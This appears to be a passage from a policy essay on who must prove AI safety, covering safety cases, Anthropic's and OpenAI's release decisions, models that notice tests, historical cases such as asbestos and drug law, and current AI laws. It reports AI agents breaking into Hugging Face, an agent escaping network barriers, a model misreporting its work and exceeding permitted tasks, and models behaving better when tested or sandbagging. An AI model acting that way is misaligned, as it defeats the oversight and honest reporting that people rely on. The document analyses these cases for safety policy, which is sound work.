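Governments also need to hear about near misses. The agents' internet access in May had no known victim, but it was the most useful warning anyone had. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. According to The Next Web, that duty begins when a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the research model that led the attack. Outside investigators can also miss early warnings. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs missed in May and June.

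Developers could prove that they can withdraw a deployed model. The developer of a hosted model could switch it off for a sample of willing customers, measure how long this took, and check whether a hospital or bank could return to its earlier system without serious disruption. It could repeat the test every year as customers came to depend on the model more. No developer could pass this test for published weights, so any evidence for withholding them has to exist before release.

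## Whether anyone can show that an AI system is safe

Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it avoids the problem of evidence that arrives too late. But the rule is fair only if the developer of a safe system could satisfy it. Critics say nobody could, because no one knows what a proof of safety for a large AI model would look like. They argue that requiring one would in effect ban every model, including the harmless ones.

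The critics also doubt that a looser requirement would help much. A regulator might accept a report of several thousand pages, which only the biggest companies could afford to write. Or it might ask for proof of something narrow, such as that a chatbot never uses a racial slur, which has little to do with whether the chatbot could help someone attack a power station. In their view, a duty to show safety makes sense only once engineers can tell a safe design from an unsafe one.

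The critics are right that no developer could prove an AI system safe with certainty, a standard that no aircraft or medicine could meet either. But a rule requiring developers to show safety can set the standard at acceptable risk instead. In the earlier example, where a harmful release was nine times as bad as a mistaken restriction, the developer would have to show that the probability of harm was below 0.1. Whether that amounts to a ban depends on how well developers can estimate the risk.

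### How a safety case works

Six British industries already use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to catastrophic risks from AI. Under this approach, a developer has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below a limit, such as 0.1 per cent. The developer needs a new assessment to keep using the system after that period.

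Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that writes and runs software. Its safety case would have six steps:

1. Describe the whole system and where people will use it, including the filters that check the agent's work and the staff who review alerts.
2. Replace "it won't cause a catastrophe" with particular outcomes to rule out, such as an attack on a power grid or the theft of the model's weights.
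3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who retrain the model will keep to the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one agent and the filter that watches it.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause any of those outcomes by itself.
6. Show that the parts are also unlikely to cause them together.

The last step is easy to neglect. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate with one another, which studying a single agent would not have revealed.

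Clymer and colleagues group the arguments a developer can use into four kinds:

- The system is unable to cause the catastrophe, even without restrictions.
- It could do so if unrestricted, but control measures prevent it.
- It could cause the catastrophe despite those measures, but it is trustworthy and reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- AI advisers whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of human experts conclude that it is safe.

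They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. To argue that a model cannot cause a particular harm, testers first work out how someone might use it to do so, then set it harmless tasks that need the same skills. They also train it to do those tasks as well as it can. If it still fails, that is good evidence that it cannot cause the harm, though users may later find a method the testers missed, such as combining the model with other software.

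Arguments from trustworthiness are harder to make. Customers may use a model in situations unlike any of the tests, and an input too rare to appear in testing could make it misbehave badly. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that such arguments would probably need fundamental research advances. They rated sixteen sample arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

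A low estimate of risk also depends on the argument behind it being correct. Imagine that a developer calculates a risk of 0.05 per cent, comfortably below the limit of 0.1. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake, and the real risk would then be 10 per cent, the overall risk is

0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.25%,

which is over the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the developer would gain little by making the original calculation more precise. Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

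AI companies have since begun to adopt the method. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would place the burden of proof on the developer well before deployment. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The critics are therefore partly right, since even a company that favours safety cases does not think it can yet meet those industries' standards.

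### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4, a model it could not show to be harmless. The company's own rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the requirement also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold, so uncertainty was enough to require the stricter safeguards.

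Anthropic published its main results in the model's system card, a report that accompanied the release.

| Test | Limit set by Anthropic | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score without the model is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% indicates it | 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts |
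| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on at least 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | None fixed | Substantially more risk at some stages, but also critical errors |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. Every plan still contained critical failures.

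The ratio of 2.53 is within the limit of 2.8, so Anthropic could have declared that the model passed. But Anthropic reports a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points on both averages. If the true scores were at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The results were therefore compatible with both an acceptable risk and one that Anthropic considered significant. The company concluded that it could not rule out the dangerous ability, and released the model with the stricter safeguards. It said it might remove them if further study showed that the model did not need them.

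This was a show-safety rule with a milder default than "no release". The earlier example, which assigned losses of 1 and 9 to the two mistakes, shows why a milder default can make sense. Suppose safeguards prevent 80 per cent of the harm but add a loss of 0.05, because they slow the system down and sometimes refuse honest users. If p is the probability that the system is harmful, releasing it with safeguards has an expected loss of 0.05 + p × 1.8. That is lower than the expected loss from releasing it without them when p is above about 0.007, and lower than the expected loss from blocking it when p is below about 0.34. Between those figures, a developer that can't settle whether the system is harmful should release it with safeguards.

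### From claim to evidence to gap

Anthropic then needed to show that the safeguards were good enough. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is close to a safety case for the narrow risk that the model gives someone with basic scientific training enough help to make a weapon of mass destruction. It relies on control measures, mainly filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The table sets out the argument's main claims.

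| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A novice would need the model's help for weeks or months | Advice from biosecurity experts | A short exchange might be enough to produce a useful plan |
| It is very hard to get that much help past the filters | In a public contest, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only 4 answered all eight, each after at least 33 hours | The contest used earlier filters and questions about chemical weapons |
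| Anthropic could quickly fix a method of getting past the filters | It can often adjust the filters within 1 to 10 days, and pays up to $26,000 for reports of such methods | Someone could keep a method secret, and some fixes would take weeks or months |
| An attacker could not steal the weights and run the model without filters | More than 100 security controls | The controls are mainly for attackers who do not work for a government |

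The argument still has some value despite these gaps. The contest is good evidence that ordinary users would fail, and Anthropic could repeat it with the filters it actually uses. The first gap is harder to close, because it depends on how people would go about making a weapon.

Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet put a reliable number on the risk of a catastrophe, so it did not try to show that the probability was below 0.1 per cent or any other figure. It asked whether it had put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, and expressly did not require safeguards that work every time. A developer can meet that standard, so requiring it would not amount to a ban. But two honest evaluators could disagree about which obstacles are significant.

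Writing a plan is also different from carrying it out. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question whether such tests measure the danger itself. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot that tested basic laboratory work. People with access to Claude did no better than people with only the internet, but there were just eight participants, and all of them did surprisingly well. The result is weak evidence that the model gave no help, and a small reason to worry that laboratory skill is less of a barrier than many experts had thought. In September 2025, Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger study.

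Most developers had less evidence than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. An outside judge would have had to make the other six run such a trial before applying the same standard to them.

### What the companies require of themselves

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also puts the burden on the developer once a model is capable enough. OpenAI may not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development.

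| Rules | What the company has to show | What happens if it can't | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model is far enough below the danger threshold | It applies stricter safeguards | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk from a highly capable model | It does not deploy the model | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee |
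| OpenAI, November 2026 | The model and its safeguards are good enough for the next stage: research, internal use or public release | The model stays at its present stage | OpenAI's own safety review, with oversight by a board committee |

The bottom row comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), under which the company also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

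These rules leave the standard of proof vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the company needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the adjustment. One careless company could therefore lower the standard at another. Plans like these were also voluntary in the United States when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, as the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out.

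In early August 2026, OpenAI applied its rules to GPT-6 Astra and could not rule out that the model had critical abilities in cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and estimates that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did have critical abilities but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

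On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. The model had improved in that it gave up less often on difficult work. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but the obstacle is sometimes a limit the user wanted it to respect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

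If critics had needed to show harm before a release could be stopped, and only injuries to people outside OpenAI had counted, GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have gone on sale. If test results had counted as evidence of risk, the critics might have stopped it, but only if they had been able to see the results, which belonged to OpenAI. The two decisions also count against the claim that a duty to show safety must be either a ban or a formality, since one model passed and the other failed.

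But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. Its tests gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, the model that passed, never did. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident and a model can get better at avoiding one kind of misconduct while getting worse at avoiding another, so a safety case that included only one result would mislead its readers.

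In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and records. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. This resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues recommended, though OpenAI still makes the decision.

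### Models that notice tests

Test results are useful only if a model behaves similarly in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported that some models can detect when they are being tested. Such a model might behave better during tests than after release.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could appear much safer than it is. Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 2 per cent of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent of the tasks testers give it, they will see unauthorised actions in only 0.1 per cent of tasks (5 per cent of 2 per cent). If it suspected nothing during real work, the rate there would be 20 times as high.

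That is a bad case, and a real model might not be like this. It might consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way. If it suspects a test just as often during ordinary work, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. Testers would need to know how often it suspects a test in real use, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

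Testers could compare the cases in which the model raised the possibility of a test with those in which it didn't, but in this example only about 50 of the 1,000 tests would be of the second kind. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 50, its true rate of misconduct when it suspects nothing could still be as high as 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A model might also notice a test without giving any sign of it. More realistic tests, such as ones built from records of real work, would help.

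Test awareness most weakens arguments that a model is trustworthy, because they depend on the model choosing to behave well when it could do otherwise. Arguments from inability are also at risk if a model deliberately does badly on tests. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Arguments from control depend less on whether the model would behave well unprompted, because testers assume it will try to cause harm and check whether the safeguards stop it. A developer whose models notice most tests therefore has good reason to rely more on control, at least until the models are powerful enough to defeat the safeguards.

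### Whether the predictions come true

A safety case includes predictions that people can check after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access. These failures were important, but the small release revealed them before the public had the model.

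Another check came on 20 September 2026. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening the barriers between its research systems and the internet, but an agent in training got through a weakness in the network and reached a public chatbot, Mint reports. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, well within OpenAI's 30-minute target, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. A safety argument that relied on the barriers alone would have been wrong, while one that also relied on monitoring would have been right about detection but perhaps too optimistic about how quickly staff would respond.

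Years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that safety cases are sound, just as Challenger's nine successful flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The smaller claims inside a safety case are much easier to check. Before each release, a developer could publish a forecast of how often the model will act without permission, how many hours skilled testers will need to get past its filters, and how quickly staff will stop it after an alert. Independent auditors could then measure the same things over the following year. If unauthorised actions were usually about three times as common as developers had forecast, a regulator could require forecasts of no more than a third of the rate it would accept. If the forecasts bore no relation to what happened, the critics would be right that developers cannot yet show safety. A rule requiring them to show it would then either keep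 every advanced model off the market or let models through on the basis of paperwork.

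## Which mistake has cost more with earlier technologies

People who want AI developers to show safety first often cite asbestos, which governments allowed for a century after the first warnings. Their opponents cite medicines and crops that regulators held back. These cases leave little doubt that either mistake can kill many people, but the evidence is too uneven to show which has done more harm overall.

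### A century of asbestos

The 2001 volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers fourteen hazards, including radiation and asbestos. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg follow the British case from the first warning to the ban.

| Year | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | A factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reports that asbestos dust has injured workers' lungs | None |
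| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work | A British inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
| 1911 | Experiments on rats suggest that the dust is harmful | Officials press for ventilation, but in 1912 and 1917 find too little evidence to go further |
| 1930 | A study of 363 workers finds asbestosis, a lung disease, in a quarter of them, and in 66% of those with 20 years' service | Dust rules in 1931, with two prosecutions by 1968 |
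| 1955 | Workers with 20 years' exposure have ten times the expected risk of lung cancer | The factory's directors try to suppress the study |
| 1960–64 | Researchers link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year | New rules in 1969, which take no account of cancer |
| 1998–99 | | Britain and the European Union ban all asbestos |

Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos in the European Union over the following decades. They cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that the country would have had 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, so by these estimates the earlier ban would have prevented almost two-thirds of them.

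A show-harm rule explains only part of this loss. By 1930 researchers had shown that asbestos harmed workers, and by 1964 most experts accepted that it caused mesothelioma. An official who followed a show-harm rule honestly would have had enough evidence to impose strict controls in the 1930s and to ban most uses in the 1960s. The harm to the 34,000 Dutch victims therefore came mainly from ignoring proof. The demand for proof caused harm earlier, when British officials twice decided that the evidence was insufficient.

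Proof of harm was harder to use because the diseases developed slowly. Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40. Factories became less dusty in the meantime, so companies could always say that the deaths came from old conditions and that current ones were safe. Montague Murray, the London doctor who saw the first reported case, had already told the 1906 inquiry that the disease was becoming less likely because factories were taking more care over dust.

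Asbestos also did some good. It insulated boilers, and one writer claimed in 1919 that it could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. A strict rule requiring proof of safety before use would have delayed those benefits for a long time, because ruling out a cancer that takes 40 years to appear takes 40 years. A ban in 1965 would have sacrificed much less, because some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s, and substitutes for most other uses were available by the 1970s.

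### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Asbestos would be a misleading guide if governments had also restricted many harmless things. The agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but got no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more widely and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

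They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they turned first to international scientific bodies, then to national agencies, and to journal articles if neither had reported.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
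| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Genetically modified crops |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent food poisoning |
| False alarm | 4 | The sweetener saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, but that does not give an error rate for precaution, because nobody knows how many precautions governments took in all. Of the 32 cases they classified as real or false, four were false, or one in eight. If half of the uncertain cases also turned out to be false and the rest real, the share would rise to 20 in 64, nearly a third.

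Their method also puts a burden of proof on anyone who says a restriction was a mistake, because a case doesn't count as a false alarm if the evidence stays uncertain. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes the more serious criticism that an earlier version of the study labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated some reported links between a substance and a disease as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

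Even a real risk may not justify a restriction. DDT is on Hansen and Tickner's list of real risks, but it also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and the two effects have to be compared. By their definition, a ban that addressed a real risk would not be a false alarm, even if it caused a thousand deaths and prevented ten.

Only one of the four accepted cases involved holding a new technology back. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped approving new uses of food irradiation in the late 1960s and resumed in the 1980s, after the World Health Organization had judged irradiated food safe. For saccharin, regulators required only warning labels, and fear of a corn disease led officials to have farmers plant more corn.

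In the swine flu scare of 1976, the precaution was to give a new product to millions of people quickly rather than to restrict one. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population after a new strain appeared among soldiers. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme, following reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer.

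### Nuclear power in Japan and Golden Rice

Critics of precaution often regard restricting nuclear power and genetically modified crops as its most expensive mistakes, but Hansen and Tickner count neither as a false alarm in their review. Economists have tried to estimate what restricting each cost.

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, all of Japan's nuclear stations stopped operating and fossil fuels replaced them. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to use less energy, which increased deaths in very cold weather. No deaths had been directly attributed to radiation from the accident, though projections put the eventual total at 130. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people. Neidell and colleagues calculate that, if their results hold for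 the whole country, the higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident and evacuation combined.

This is good evidence that the shutdown did serious harm, but it doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other stations could only prevent another accident, and nobody knows how likely one was. If a second accident would have been as deadly as the first, the shutdown would have had to prevent at least one in those four years to save more lives than it took. If it would have been twenty times as deadly, a 5 per cent chance of preventing it would have been roughly enough. The government could also have kept the stations closed and helped people with their heating bills.

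The evacuation further complicates the comparison because it was also a precaution. Someone could attribute its 1,232 deaths to caution instead of nuclear power, but the evacuation may be one reason radiation killed so few people.

Golden Rice is a genetically modified crop whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that the delay in approving the crop led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over a decade. The model assumes that the crop was available from about 2000 and that farmers would have adopted it gradually.

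Wesseler and Zilberman also estimate how costly India's government must have believed the crop to be, at US$199 million a year. People could easily mistake this figure for a measured loss. They use Arrow and Fisher's idea of option value to calculate how large the feared costs would have to be for waiting to make sense. Because they infer the figure partly from the delay, it can't be independent evidence of what caused the delay.

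The estimate of lost life years depends heavily on when the rice was ready for use. Different forms contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, so someone would need to eat about 22 times as much of the weakest form as of the richest to get the same amount. Breeders developed richer forms after the 1999 prototype. If a useful crop became available several years later than the model assumes, regulators are responsible for only part of the loss. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered critics of the article and maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

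Whatever the correct number is, the case shows that a restriction can also do irreversible harm. A child who has gone blind for lack of vitamin A stays blind even if the government later approves the crop.

### How American drug law moved the burden

American drug law offers better evidence about the burden of proof itself, because Congress shifted that burden in steps and economists studied the results. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Companies could then sell a new medicine without first showing that it was safe, and the next year Congress made them submit evidence of safety first.

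| Date | What the company must show before sale | If the FDA doesn't decide | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1938 | Nothing | The drug goes on sale | No delay | Deaths from untested medicines |
| 1938 | Safety | The drug goes on sale after 180 days at most | Thalidomide stays off the US market | Some delay |
| 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | The drug stays off the market | Fewer useless drugs and closer control of trials | 61% fewer new drugs a year |
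| 1992, for some serious illnesses | Safety and an early sign that the drug is likely to work | The drug stays off the market | Earlier treatment | Some drugs later prove ineffective |
| 2020, for Covid-19 vaccines | Known and likely benefits greater than the risks | The vaccine stays off the market | Earlier vaccination | Less knowledge of rare and long-term effects |

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) points out that the FDA kept it off the American market under the 1938 safety law. But some American doctors had received it for experiments, which the law barely regulated. The disaster was therefore a good argument for keeping the existing safety rule and regulating experiments more closely. It was a weaker argument for requiring proof that drugs work, an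 idea that came from earlier Senate hearings about overpriced medicines of doubtful value.

In 1962 Congress adopted both changes and removed the 180-day limit, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Under the 1938 law, the company already had to produce evidence of safety, but it could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object in time.

The number of new chemical formulas reaching the market fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman's model, based on the size of the drug market, predicted about 41 a year without the new law. A worldwide shortage of ideas is unlikely to explain the fall, because the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

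Losing 25 drugs a year would hardly matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if many of the old drugs had been useless, doctors would have learned this from experience and sales would have fallen. He found that drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that the law prevented little waste while depriving patients of many valuable drugs, and put the net loss at $330–400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

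But steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works. Many patients would recover without the drug, and their doctors may credit it anyway, which is why researchers run controlled trials. Expert reviews by the American Medical Association give the law some support. Of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62, a fifth seemed ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with about a tenth of the 94 introduced in 1964–70. Peltzman replies that even on pessimistic assumptions, waste on the earlier drugs came to only about $17 million a year.

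More importantly, his estimate leaves out safety, which he treated in a separate study. If preventing a death is worth $1 million, the law would have broken even by preventing 330 to 400 deaths a year. So Peltzman's figures are strong evidence that the stricter burden reduced innovation, but they can't establish that it made Americans worse off.

The burden also affected who could develop drugs. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major reason drug development became more expensive and risky, and that innovation became concentrated in large multinational companies.

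Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, such as a change in a blood test, and required companies to confirm the benefit afterwards. This helped people with AIDS, who could not wait for years of trials. The weakness is that a drug can stay on the market for years after the later trial fails. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023.

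Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He also argues that studies of drug regulation should count what patients do while they wait for a drug to be approved, because many turn to treatments that the FDA doesn't regulate and that may be unsafe or useless. Keeping a drug off the market can therefore expose patients to other risks.

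### Why the losses cannot simply be added up

The main estimates use different units and compare the past with different imaginary alternatives.

| Case | Estimated loss | Imagined alternative | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in the Netherlands | 34,000 victims | A ban in 1965 | Any benefits of asbestos after 1965 |
| US drug law of 1962 | $330–400 million a year | No new law | Injuries and deaths that the law prevented |
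| Japan's nuclear shutdown | More than about 1,360 deaths in four years | Lower electricity prices | Accidents that the shutdown may have prevented |
| Golden Rice in India | 1.4 million life years in a decade | A usable crop from about 2000 | Delays that regulators did not cause |

Asbestos and Golden Rice can be roughly compared by life years lost. If each person who died from asbestos lost 15 years of life, the forecast for the European Union would come to between 3.8 and 6 million life years over 35 years, or 110,000 to 170,000 a year. Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate for Golden Rice is 140,000 a year. On these assumptions, the mistake of permitting asbestos and the alleged mistake of restricting Golden Rice did about equal harm each year. However, nobody can identify a child whom Golden Rice would have saved, whereas pathologists can find asbestos disease in a particular patient.

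The harms that a restriction prevents are usually just as hard to see. Thalidomide is an exception, because Americans could see the birth defects it caused in Europe. If every country had refused the drug, nobody would have known how much harm the refusal had prevented, and economists might now be estimating only the benefit that patients lost by not having it as a sleeping pill.

The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. That is true of asbestos, where a ban would have closed factories at once and prevented cancers decades afterwards. With medicines, the costs of prevention are often harder to see. Injuries caused by a drug make the news, but deaths that occur while a useful drug awaits approval are hard to tell apart from other deaths from the disease.

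The people who choose the cases also tend to favour one side. The agency's first volume contained only hazards on which governments had acted too late. Gee had visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union's safety adviser, so he had first-hand knowledge but had also taken a side in the dispute. Most of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from a few works written to collect exaggerated fears. A fairer study would take all the warnings scientists raised in one year, say 1970, and find out which were right, what governments did and what that cost.

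### What carries over to AI

The difficulty with slow diseases also applies to AI, where products change faster. By the time researchers had established that the tutoring system in the earlier example weakened pupils' writing, its developer would have replaced the model several times. The developer could reply that the harm came from an old model and that the new one was better, and nobody would know whether this was right for several more years. A show-harm rule for slow harms therefore needs to let evidence about one model count against similar later ones, unless the developer can explain what has changed.

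Evidence about a technology can leave out the people it harmed. Workers at British asbestos plants used to point to the healthy pensioners who came to the factory's annual party, but the workers whom asbestos had killed were not there. An AI company that surveys its current customers has a similar problem, since people harmed by the product may have stopped using it or never been customers.

Drug law is evidence that a heavier burden of proof reduces the number of new products and favours large companies, and there is no obvious reason why AI would be different. The history of drug law also suggests intermediate rules, such as giving the regulator a deadline, or accepting weaker evidence at first and requiring more later. Accepting weaker evidence at first makes more sense for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, than for published weights. But withdrawal can be slow even when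 it is possible. The FDA took more than three years to take the drug Makena off the market after it failed a trial.

Mulligan's point about substitutes also applies to AI. If a regulator holds back a carefully tested model, some people will use a less careful company's model, or one with published weights. The regulator has to compare the new model with what people would use instead.

The numbers from drug law are harder to apply to AI. A trial can compare patients who take a drug for its stated purpose with patients who don't, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no trial can measure how often it will help someone start an epidemic. Most of a drug's dangers also fall on patients, who can weigh them against the benefits they hope for. Asbestos is closer to AI in this respect, since it killed people who had only lived near a factory or with someone who worked in one.

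None of these technologies could have killed most of humanity, and the historical record couldn't include one that did, because nobody would be left to record it. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to chatbots and hiring software but a poor one to the most dangerous models. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people is an expected loss of a million lives, more than twice the highest forecast for asbestos in the European Union. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is a thousand lives, fewer than Neidell and colleagues attribute to Japan's electricity prices. We can't learn which of those chances is closer to the truth by counting the victims of asbestos or delayed medicines.

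## Who must prove what in current AI law and proposals

Lawmakers have had to assign burdens of proof for AI without knowing how dangerous the most powerful models are. Most rules in force require developers to produce information about risk, but let them release a model without persuading anyone that it is safe. Several American proposals would let the government stop a release, and they differ mainly in how much the government would have to show first.

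| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The provider: its system meets the Act's requirements | Usually itself; an outside body for some products | Compliance with the requirements | The system stays off the market, once the checks apply |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer: it has assessed and reduced large-scale risks | European Commission | Compliance with its duties | The model can be on sale |
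| California's SB 53 | The developer: how it manages catastrophic risks | The public and state officials | Disclosure, not safety | The model can be on sale |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Nobody has to show anything | Federal agencies may test the model | None published | The developer may wait up to 30 days |
| US order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Anthropic: it has dealt with the danger | Commerce Department | "Appropriate safeguards" | Both models go offline |
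| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department: the model is dangerous | A federal judge | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Government: the company's actions are dangerous | The commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Development continues |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer: it has submitted its model for testing | Energy Department | Compliance with the testing programme | The model stays off the market |
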